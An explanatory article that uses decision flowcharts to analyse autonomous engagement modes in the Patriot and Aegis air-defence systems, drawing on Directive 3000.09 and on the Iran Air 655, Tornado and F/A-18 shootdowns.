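# Decision flowcharts for autonomous weapon engagement, with Patriot and Aegis compared

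## The decision to fire and how a flowchart represents it

A decision flowchart for weapon engagement is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an instruction to fire, hold fire, or get a person's approval first. Armed forces use such charts, whether drawn or written out as rules, to settle in advance when a weapon may choose its own targets and fire at them without a person approving each shot. Air defence crews have long faced this problem because they may have a minute or less between the first warning and the impact. Patriot, a land-based missile battery of the US Army, and Aegis, the combat system aboard many US Navy warships, both entered service in the 1980s and have a mode for such cases. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can select targets and fire at them under human supervision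 when an attack leaves too little time for a person to respond.

### One engagement from radar echo to result

A missile battery guarding an airfield might have a radar, a control cabin with an operator at a screen, and a few launchers. Detection happens when the radar picks up an echo, say 40 kilometres out, and the signal processor separates it from birds, rain and hills. As more echoes arrive, the software joins them into a track, which is the system's record of one object's position, speed, course and presumed identity.

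The next step, usually the hardest, is to identify the object. The battery sends a radio query called IFF (identification, friend or foe), which friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply. The operator or the software also compares the object's speed, height and route with those of airliners, returning fighters and cruise missiles. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since a friendly pilot's transponder may have failed.

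A person or machine must then decide whether to select the track as a target under the rules of engagement, which are the orders that state when and against what a force may fire. If several tracks qualify, the battery also needs an order of priority and a launch time for each. Firing includes the launch, the interceptor's flight towards the target and the detonation. The last step is to assess whether the interceptor hit and whether the target needs another. If it does, the sequence returns to the decision. Strictly, an "engagement" lasts from the decision to attack a particular target until the weapon hits, misses or is stopped.

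Scharre and Horowitz divide an engagement into tasks, from acquiring and tracking a target through aiming, prioritising and timing to homing and detonation. They found that militaries already gave machines most of these tasks. In 2015, however, militaries rarely let a weapon select and engage targets entirely on its own.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows why a crew might want to hand over the decision as well. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers those 40 kilometres in 160 seconds, and a missile flying at 1,000 metres a second covers them in 40 seconds. If the operator needs 15 seconds to look at a track and approve a shot, four targets arriving together take a minute. That leaves time to deal with four aircraft, but four missiles would land before the operator had finished. The real margin is smaller in both cases because the interceptors also need time to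 fly out. Requiring approval for every shot therefore does little harm against the aircraft but may mean losing the airfield to the missiles.

A person's part in the decision can begin before the radar detects anything, though. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense published military doctrine into a longer cycle with four phases: setting objectives, choosing targets and the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase, but the decision to use force can originate in any of the first three. At the airfield, somebody sited the battery, wrote the rules of engagement and set the firing mode, perhaps days before the radar echo appeared. If the mode was automatic, much of the decision to fire had already been made.

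### Autonomous, operator-supervised, semi-autonomous

Countries have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The most relevant definition for Patriot and Aegis is in the glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous weapon system "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

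The classification depends on who selects the target, and the glossary defines selecting fairly strictly. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a general class, such as every aircraft of a certain model, does not. If the operator at the airfield points to four tracks on the screen and orders the battery to shoot them down, the operator has selected them. The battery is then a semi-autonomous system, even though software found the four, tracked them, proposed their identity, ranked them and will choose the second of launch. If the operator instead sets the battery to shoot at any ballistic missile that crosses the ridge, the operator has named only a class. The battery is then an autonomous system, because the software will select the targets.

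By the same test, a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself after launch, can count as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target before launch. The equipment alone may not determine which label applies, because one battery can switch between semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. The Department of Defense classes a system with both modes as autonomous for the purpose of official approval.

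Much public discussion uses a different vocabulary, in which a person is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. As Scharre and Horowitz explain these phrases, a machine with a human in the loop performs a task, then waits for a person before it continues. With a human on the loop, it continues by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, it continues and nobody can step in. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "in" to the directive's semi-autonomous category, "on" to operator-supervised, and "out of" to autonomous.

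The first pair matches well, and the last only loosely. The directive never uses the loop phrases, and its autonomous category includes operator-supervised systems. A weapon can therefore be officially autonomous, meaning that it needs no further human input to fire, even when an operator is supervising it and can stop it.

Scharre and Horowitz think it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task it performs alone, and this caution applies to both vocabularies. For example, a person may be in the loop for selecting the target but not for the detonation, and automatic detonation worries few people.

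People also disagree about what counts as "the weapon". Scharre and Horowitz take a weapon system to include the sensor, launcher, targeting process and communication links as well as the munition, so their definition clearly covers the software in the battery's control cabin. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Bondar and Mande object that people still apply the definition mainly to the drone or munition that delivers the force. They want it to cover any software that selects targets and directs other weapons against them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing terms over replacing them. The disagreement matters in practice because President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and a review every year after that, in the White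 House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June. The definitions quoted above are from the January 2023 edition.

### The parts of a flowchart

A flowchart has four kinds of part. The start is the event that triggers the process. A decision block holds one question. A branch is the line that leads from an answer to the next question or an outcome, and an outcome is a point where the process ends.

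In this example, the airfield has a second weapon, an automatic gun for use against small drones. Friendly drones at this base carry IFF transponders. The flowchart starts with a new track, or new radar data on an existing one, followed by three questions.

| Decision block | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the object inside the closed zone over the airfield? | Go to question 2 | Hold fire |
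| 2. Has it answered the IFF query as a friend? | Hold fire | Go to question 3 |
| 3. Will it reach the parked aircraft in under 15 seconds? | Fire automatically; the operator can stop the gun | Ask the operator to approve the shot |

Suppose a drone enters the zone, gives no IFF reply and flies at 30 metres a second towards aircraft 600 metres away. It is 20 seconds from them, so the answer to the third question is no and the gun waits for approval. If the operator hesitates for six seconds, the drone is 420 metres, or 14 seconds, away. The software runs through the chart again with the new data, the third answer is now yes, and the gun fires, although the operator has neither approved nor refused the shot. Each line of the chart seems harmless, but together they mean that an operator who is unsure and wants the gun to hold has to say so quickly.

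The wording of the second question matters just as much. A friendly drone with a dead transponder has not answered as a friend, so it passes to question 3 and may be shot down. If the question were instead "Has an operator confirmed the object as hostile?", with "no" leading to "hold fire", that drone would not be fired on, but neither would an attacking drone that nobody has had time to confirm. A yes-or-no question has no branch for "we don't know", so whoever writes the chart has to send the unknown cases down one side or the other. In air defence, where identification is often the weak step, this choice can matter more than anything else in the chart.

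### Three charts and who answers them

The gun's chart is an example of engagement logic, the conditions that a weapon's own software checks before it fires or recommends firing. The software runs these checks for every track, in seconds or less, using only sensor data and the crew's settings. It cannot assess whether 15 seconds was a sensible threshold or whether the gun should be in automatic mode at the time.

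Employment and approval charts cover decisions that allow more time than the decision to fire. An employment chart helps a commander decide, over hours or days, whether a system already in service may fire automatically in a given operation. Its questions concern the expected threat, the friendly and civilian traffic nearby, and the crew. An approval chart helps officials decide, over the years in which a weapon goes from design to service, what review it needs before the armed forces develop or field it. The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 includes an approval chart.

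The question "May this weapon fire by itself?" could head all three flowcharts, with a different meaning in each. In the engagement logic, the question is whether a particular track meets the conditions for a shot at that moment, and a wrong answer can kill someone within seconds. For the commander, it is whether the software should be allowed to run through its checks without waiting for a person, given the location, the enemy and the friendly aircraft in the air. A wrong answer from the commander has no effect until a track appears that the software handles wrongly, but it may then affect every track that follows.

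For the officials, the question is even further removed from the decision to fire. The directive sets out when a system with a certain degree of autonomy must go through an extra review on top of the usual ones. It neither bans nor authorises any type of weapon, though Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a widespread belief, inside the Defense Department as well as outside, that it bans certain kinds. An official who works through the approval chart and finds that a gun needs no extra review has not decided that the gun may fire at anything by itself.

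Keeping the charts separate also helps clarify a phrase that often causes confusion. The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be designed so that its commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the wording has lacked a clear definition. According to the Congressional Research Service, it refers to broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. On that reading, a commander who spends a day on the employment chart may supply much of the required judgement before any target exists. Whether that is enough is open to dispute, but the dispute is about which chart the human judgement should go into and how much of it can safely come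 early.

The three charts constrain one another. Before a weapon that needs the extra review enters development, the reviewing officials must verify that its engagement logic and the plan for using it together account for the risk to people and things that are not targets. Commanders must use a weapon in a way that is consistent with its design, testing and approval. They can be stricter than the officials were, but must return to the officials before going beyond what was approved.

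Suppose the officials have approved the airfield's gun for automatic fire, and a rescue helicopter with a broken transponder is due at noon. The helicopter will enter the closed zone, give no IFF reply and head straight for the parked aircraft. It will therefore meet every condition for a shot in the gun's software. Only the commander, who knows about the helicopter, can switch off the automatic mode before it arrives.

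## Aegis from the 1980s: firing rules entered by the crew

The US Navy designed Aegis in the late 1960s and developed it through the 1970s because it feared that missiles would reach its ships faster than crews could deal with them. Egyptian missile boats had sunk the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967. The Navy expected that in a war, Soviet bombers, submarines and ships would fire at a carrier group together, so that dozens of missiles would arrive within minutes. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander, describes Aegis as a single system that covers every step from detection to kill. Its main radar can search for targets, track more than 100 of them and guide interceptors at the same time.

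### How many seconds a ship has

Many anti-ship missiles are sea-skimmers, which fly a few metres above the water. The curve of the earth hides them until they are close, however powerful the radar. A radar can first detect a low object at a distance of roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the object in metres. With the antenna at 16 metres and the missile at 4 metres, that gives 4.12 × (4 + 2), or about 25 kilometres.

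A missile flying just below the speed of sound, at 300 metres a second, covers 25 kilometres in 83 seconds. One flying at three times the speed of sound, about 1,000 metres a second, takes 25 seconds. In the 1988 engagement described below, the first launch came 17 seconds after the captain turned the firing key. With the same delay, even if the captain turned the key the instant the faster missile was detected at 25 kilometres, the first interceptor would launch when the missile was 8 kilometres away, with 8 seconds left before impact. Against a single slower missile, the crew has perhaps a minute to think. Detection ranges vary, since some weather bends radar waves over the horizon and rough seas can hide a missile well inside it.

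### What the crew enters and what the switch does

The crew tells Aegis in advance how to treat such tracks by entering if-then rules called doctrine statements. According to Montgomery, the "if" part can refer to a track's range, bearing, altitude, course, speed, identity label and IFF reply, as well as whether it is inbound, how close it will pass to the ship, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water.

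The "then" part can be an action other than firing. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (US Department of Defense, 1988), the report of the Navy's inquiry into the 1988 engagement, lists statements that were active aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes. One sent IFF queries to radar tracks every minute. Another alerted the crew to inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 nautical miles away (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres). A third labelled a track "assumed enemy" if its identity was still unknown and it was at least 30 nautical miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. None of these fired a weapon, but a firing statement can use an identity label as a condition, so one rule may set off another.

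For statements that do concern firing, the crew also chooses how much Aegis does alone. In manual control, operators order each step. In semi-automatic control, the software handles some of the steps. Auto SM, named after the Navy's Standard Missile, automates more but still needs a person to act before launch. In Auto-Special, Aegis fires without waiting for the crew, who can only step in to stop it. The track must still meet the conditions of an active statement, so the web page *AEGIS Combat System (AI)* is too broad when it describes Auto-Special as a mode for engaging "all detected threats". *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), more accurately lists Aegis among weapons that can select and engage targets "under defined conditions".

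Before a deployment, the crew collects the characteristics of the threats it is likely to meet. Operators then write general statements and statements for particular threats, which they should revise when the ship moves to a new region. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, also refers to doctrine that the crew inserts by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". More senior officers hold the authority to fire. On Vincennes, standing orders reserved it for the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's fighting on the captain's behalf.

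Exercises test the settings and the crew together, but only in the situations they include. In May 1988 Vincennes successfully fired two practice missiles off the Philippines and faced a mock attack by 17 aircraft. Its crew distinguished friendly aircraft from attackers mainly by Mode IV, a secure IFF reply from friendly military aircraft. In the Persian Gulf, neither an Iranian fighter nor an airliner would give that reply, so the exercise had not given the crew practice in telling the two apart, which they needed to do two months later. The inquiry recommended that future missile exercises include drones flying like airliners.

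The fire inhibit switch is a physical, key-operated switch that enables or disables the missile launchers. When it is off, no missile can leave the ship, regardless of which statements are active or which setting the crew has chosen. Turning it on differs from approving a target because in Auto-Special it may permit many shots. *Weapon Posture 1*, a Navy training slide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes another safeguard. In this posture, the firing devices are in place and the commander may allow automatic engagement, but operators must still put the system into "a more tactical mode" before it can fire.

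Montgomery reports that in practice the Navy uses both the wording of the statements and the switch to keep Aegis from firing until a person acts. Aegis is therefore semi-autonomous in ordinary use and becomes operator-supervised when the crew removes that requirement. Operators told Montgomery that they keep it because they regard the use of lethal force as the commanding officer's decision and do not fully trust the system. They find it hard to follow how the statements interact, and they know that coastlines and turbulent air can make the radar report false objects or miss real ones.

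Montgomery thinks this caution could sink a ship. The paper opens with an invented attack in the South China Sea, in which a destroyer set to wait for permission has less than five seconds before missiles hit it at Mach 3. The story illustrates the danger of late approval, but it can't be used to estimate how often the automatic setting would fire at something other than an incoming missile.

### A doctrine statement as decision blocks

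Suppose a ship is passing a coast from which an enemy may launch sea-skimming missiles. Its crew might enter the following statement in Auto-Special. The numbers are invented.

| Decision block | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is this an air track below 300 feet, within 12 nautical miles, on a bearing from 300° through north to 040°? | Go to question 2 | No action under this statement |
| 2. Is it flying faster than 500 knots and due to pass within one nautical mile of the ship? | Go to question 3 | No action under this statement |
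| 3. Is its identity label "unknown" or "assumed enemy"? | Go to question 4 | No action under this statement |
| 4. Has it answered the IFF query as a friend? | Hold fire | Go to question 5 |
| 5. Does the fire inhibit switch allow a launch? | Fire automatically; the crew can stop the engagement | No launch unless someone turns the key |

Another statement or an operator may still select a track that ends at "No action under this statement." The first two questions depend on radar measurements. The third depends on a label that a person or another statement may have attached minutes earlier, and the software cannot check whether the label was right. Airliners do not normally fly at 500 knots below 300 feet, so in this example the height and speed limits are their main protection. If the crew widened those limits, protecting airliners would depend mainly on the label.

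### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civil and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, had the ship's data tapes and its crew's testimony, so the evidence of what Aegis recorded is unusually good.

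Aegis detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles. A console operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as a standing order required for every track originating in Iran. About three minutes after take-off, the operator in charge of identification reported an IFF reply that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The US Department of Defense's report traces this to a display the operator had pointed at the airport and left there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, with the weather carrying the signal further than usual. Another crew member then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen.

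From then on, the crew's reports and the recorded data diverged.

| | Recorded data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | Mode II, a military reply, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude around launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the airway, 3 to 4 nautical miles from its centre | Moving into an attack position |

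Fogarty could not fully explain the reports of a descent. Navy medical staff suggested that one operator, convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, had unconsciously fitted what he saw to what he expected. The crew may also have confused track numbers. Aegis had first numbered the airliner 4474, then adopted another ship's number for it, 4131. The old number was later used for a friendly aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away, and a Vincennes operator called up that track for five seconds. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed that the crew reported for the airliner. However, the inquiry ruled out a mix-up on the data link between ships, and the similar speeds may be a coincidence.

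The public also heard the crew's version first. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Captain Will Rogers, who commanded Vincennes, was occupied mainly with the gunboats. His large screens showed the track's position, course, speed and label, but could not show its altitude in real time. His air-defence adviser had the altitude on a small display in front of him and did not check it. One officer stood up and said the track was a "possible" commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The crew had looked at the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

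Rogers told his superior that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The superior agreed, but told him to warn the aircraft first. The crew sent warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies but got no answer. Rogers held fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles, then turned the firing key a little over a minute later. One operator then selected the Standard Missile. Another requested a guidance radar, had the order confirmed by voice and pressed the button that authorised firing.

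In the case of Flight 655, people identified the aircraft, selected it as a target and ordered the shot. *AEGIS Combat System (AI)* repeats a common mistake in calling it "autonomous weapon misidentification". No track set off the ship's alert statements during the engagement. The ship's short-range gun was in automatic mode, but the crew had set it to "hold fire". Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, more usefully treat the case as one of human-machine interaction.

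Whether automatic fire would have saved the airliner depends on the statement. Under the invented statement above, the system would not have fired, because Flight 655 fails the first question by more than 12,000 feet. But if the rule had been to fire at any assumed enemy aircraft within 20 nautical miles, the system would have shot it down over a minute earlier than Rogers did, because the crew had already labeled it an assumed enemy.

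The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it. In his endorsement, included in the US Department of Defense's report, he argued that without the F-14 label the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He added that Aegis was never meant to identify aircraft types, which remained a matter for human judgement.

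If Crowe was right, a correct altitude might have changed nothing, and the more serious fault was the standing order that sent every unknown aircraft from Iran down the hostile branch. Crist promised to have that order corrected. All three officers still considered Rogers's decision reasonable given the information he had. They were judging their own armed forces, so their verdict carries less weight than the data tapes. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat, though it was not heading for his ship.

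Rogers's approval added no independent evidence about the aircraft's height or identity, because he relied on the same spoken reports that had produced the earlier answers. A flowchart whose last block reads "Does the captain approve?" can make that approval look like a check on all of them. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gun battle. The approval step did let him delay by holding fire at 20 miles, but nobody used the extra minute to look at the altitude display.

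Crowe recommended that a senior air-defence officer confirm or reject important reports, such as a change in altitude, as the captain nears the firing point. In a flowchart, this would be a separate block before the captain's decision, to check whether a second person has read the altitude from a console. On Vincennes the check would have taken seconds, and the console showed the correct altitude.

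## Patriot from the 1980s to 2003: automatic mode and the shooting down of friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases, Patriot's software showed incoming missiles that did not exist, and soldiers believed it. On Vincennes, by contrast, the crew misreported an altitude that the computer had recorded correctly.

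### Two modes for firing and two for identifying

A Patriot battery of the 1980s had a radar, up to eight launchers with four missiles each, and a truck-mounted control cabin, the only part staffed during a battle. The Department of the Army's field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) divides the work between two consoles. One operator started and monitored engagements, while the other made sure the battery did not fire at friendly aircraft. A battalion headquarters normally controlled six batteries and could order them to fire.

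The crew set the engagement mode and the identification mode separately. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the software ranked the most threatening targets in a queue, but an operator had to order each shot. In automatic engagement mode, the software selected targets from the queue and fired, while the operators watched and could override it. Under the definitions in Directive 3000.09, Patriot is semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode and operator-supervised in automatic mode.

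In manual identification mode, every track started as "unknown" and an operator had to give it an identity. In automatic identification mode, the software assigned the identity. A crew could let the software identify tracks and still keep the decision to fire. The Army preferred to automate both identification and firing. It considered automatic identification faster, more reliable and more consistent than identification by an operator, and it expected future wars to be too intense for crews to order every shot.

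John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, gives a different account of the early years in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Early studies, including his own, suggested that the automatic mode handled unusual or ambiguous aircraft poorly. Hawley writes that when Patriot entered service in 1984, the official guidance was not to use that mode. If so, the Army had reversed its position by February 1987, the date of the manual.

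### How a track got its label

Patriot's automatic identification added up points for each track, whereas an Aegis doctrine statement requires a track to meet every condition. A track gained points for behaviour expected of a friend, such as keeping to a safe-passage corridor or answering an IFF query. It lost points for behaviour expected of an enemy, such as coming from an area marked as hostile, entering prohibited airspace, appearing suddenly or jamming the radar. Speed also affected the total. The software recalculated the total every few seconds and labelled the track a friend, an assumed friend, unknown or hostile.

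The soldiers who set up the system entered the corridors and zones. They also chose one of three fixed sets of points, for peacetime, heightened alert or war, so the same flight could get different labels under different settings. The Army kept the point values secret, but invented ones show how the method works. Suppose a track loses 40 points for coming from enemy territory and 20 for entering a restricted zone, and gains 40 for keeping to the corridor and 30 for an ordinary IFF reply. Suppose also that a total of +20 or more means "assumed friend", and −50 or less means "hostile".

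A friendly bomber that returns through the corridor and answers the query scores +30, so it is classified as an assumed friend. If it stays in the corridor but its transponder is dead, it scores 0 and is unknown. If it answers but strays into the restricted zone, it scores −30 and is still unknown. If its transponder is dead and it also strays into the zone, it scores −60 and is classified as hostile.

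A valid reply in encrypted Mode IV immediately made the track a "true friend", whatever the total of the other evidence and even if an operator had labelled it hostile.

### From the label to the launch

Whether a label led to a shot depended on the weapons control status, which the crew could set for the whole area and for particular zones. Under "weapons free", the software could fire at hostile and unknown tracks. Under "weapons tight", the default, it could fire only at hostile ones. Under "weapons hold", it could fire at nothing by itself, though an operator could still order a shot at a hostile track. Simplified, the automatic mode in the 1987 manual amounts to this flowchart:

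| Decision block | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the track have any friendly label? | Hold fire | Go to question 2 |
| 2. Is it in a "weapons hold" zone? | No automatic fire | Go to question 3 |
| 3. Is it hostile, or unknown in a "weapons free" zone? | Go to question 4 | No automatic fire |
| 4. Would an interceptor launched now have a good chance of a kill? | Go to question 5 | Check again a second later |
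| 5. Has the target been in the queue for the full operator override time? | Go to question 6 | Wait |
| 6. Does it answer a last IFF query as a friend? | Cancel or hold the shot | Fire |

The override time in question 5 gave the operators a chance to look at the target and stop the shot. The crew could set it anywhere from 0 to 30 seconds, and a setting of zero guaranteed them no time. Question 6 also had a weakness, because the software skipped the IFF check if the battery's own IFF equipment was out of action. It then went on to fire, as it would if an enemy aircraft had not replied.

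Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement in progress. The manual lists many settings, but most governed how the software treated tracks in general. To save a particular aircraft, an operator had to notice that something was wrong and then change the aircraft's label or stop the shot.

### Why ballistic missiles are a different problem

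One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s US system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's software took over almost entirely once someone gave permission to start, and Hawley thinks this suited a system meant for the opening of a nuclear war. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where air traffic is denser and harder to identify.

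The Army built Patriot to fight aircraft. From 1988, upgrades also allowed it to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which follow a high arc to their targets. Hawley accepts that these engagements are too fast and complicated for the semi-automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraq's Scud missiles. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the military and Raytheon, the manufacturer, claimed success rates of up to 80 per cent, but Congress's auditors later found that Patriot had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but says that the Army left the war very confident in the automatic mode.

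Aircraft and ballistic missiles also differ in how they are identified. An aircraft may be friendly, hostile or civilian, and it can be hard to tell which, even with the help of IFF, corridors and flight plans. This problem rarely arises with a ballistic missile coming from enemy territory, because its speed and path show that it is a missile, and that is enough to identify it as hostile. This works well unless the software mistakenly classifies an aircraft as a missile. The crew then sees an incoming weapon, with little time left, and has less reason to consider whether it might be a friendly aircraft.

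### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

In the 2003 war, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes what happened at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March.

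The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent at about 18,000 feet when a nearby Patriot battery, which was watching for ballistic missiles, began tracking it. The descent matched the flight profile of an anti-radiation missile in Patriot's software, and the battery crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The battery crew had about a minute to decide, and launched. The interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

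By this account, the soldiers decided to fire and the rules of engagement allowed it, but none of the checks that should have protected the Tornado worked.

| Check | Result | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Flight profile | Matched an anti-radiation missile | The criteria covered many such missiles made around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have |
| Mode IV IFF | No reply | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit showed no warning |
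| Mode I IFF, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used | Not available | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Wider picture of the airspace | Not available | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Crew's judgement | Fire | The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system |

The battery was probably more likely to lack the codes because, without its communications equipment, it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was on its own, not that it fired without human approval.

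The Tornado's transponder fault stopped the aircraft from sending a Mode IV reply, which would have prevented the engagement. Patriot's software also treated the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so the fault helped the Tornado meet the criteria for a target.

Waiting might have saved the Tornado, because the inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay could have killed the crew, and they could not tell from the screen whether it was a missile or an aircraft.

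The Tornado's crew had no way to know of the danger either. A procedure existed for aircraft with failed IFF, but the crew could follow it only if they knew theirs had failed. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated an early report that the Tornado had missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft re-entering Kuwait. The British inquiry found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures, and that these did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

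The two governments explained the case differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that US Central Command traced the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed its procedures and rules. Caplin (2004), the British minister who released the inquiry's findings to Parliament, stressed that there was no single cause, and listed the broad missile criteria and the rules of engagement alongside the transponder. The British explanation is more useful for designing a flowchart, because transponders will sometimes fail and the other checks have to work when one does.

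### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, some commanders wanted a chance to check the target before the system fired again. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The software could still select a target, but it could not fire a missile until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what followed, drawing on a Central Command summary. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its command centre, which entered the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target. With each report, the operators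 at both batteries and the command centre grew more confident that the missile was real.

Hawley reports that the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order removed the last barrier to firing, and the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. Two interceptors flew towards the F/A-18. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, reported two flashes and tried to evade the interceptors, but he had less than ten seconds.

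The published accounts disagree about what the command centre ordered. The Washington Post says it ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News, quoting the same summary, says it ordered the battery "to launch status", that two missiles were then launched, and that soldiers broke the procedure for obtaining that status. NBC's account fits Hawley's version better. None of the three says exactly how long the crews had, though the second report came within seconds of the first.

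The accounts also differ on what the radars detected. In the press accounts, both batteries mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track and that no object was there. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. It found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be in the area.

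If Hawley is right, the software was wrong from the start to treat its condition, a ballistic missile in flight towards US troops, as met, and no question about the F/A-18's identity came up before launch. The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same interference can cause the same error in two radars.

Keeping launchers on standby was sensible, but it gave one control two meanings. In automatic mode, returning a launcher to "ready" gave permission to fire, as the firing key does on Aegis, but it sounded like an order to prepare. A flowchart therefore needs separate blocks for "Prepare to fire?" and "Fire?"

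An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army had trained it to do. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would not discipline anyone.

### 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, rated Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

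With those proportions, even a very small error rate can make a large share of the alarms false. If *p* is the chance that a friendly sortie sets off a false missile alarm, and each of the nine real missiles sets off a true one, the expected number of false alarms is 41,000 × *p*. The share of all alarms that are false is then 41,000*p* ÷ (41,000*p* + 9).

| Friendly sorties misidentified | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
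|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |

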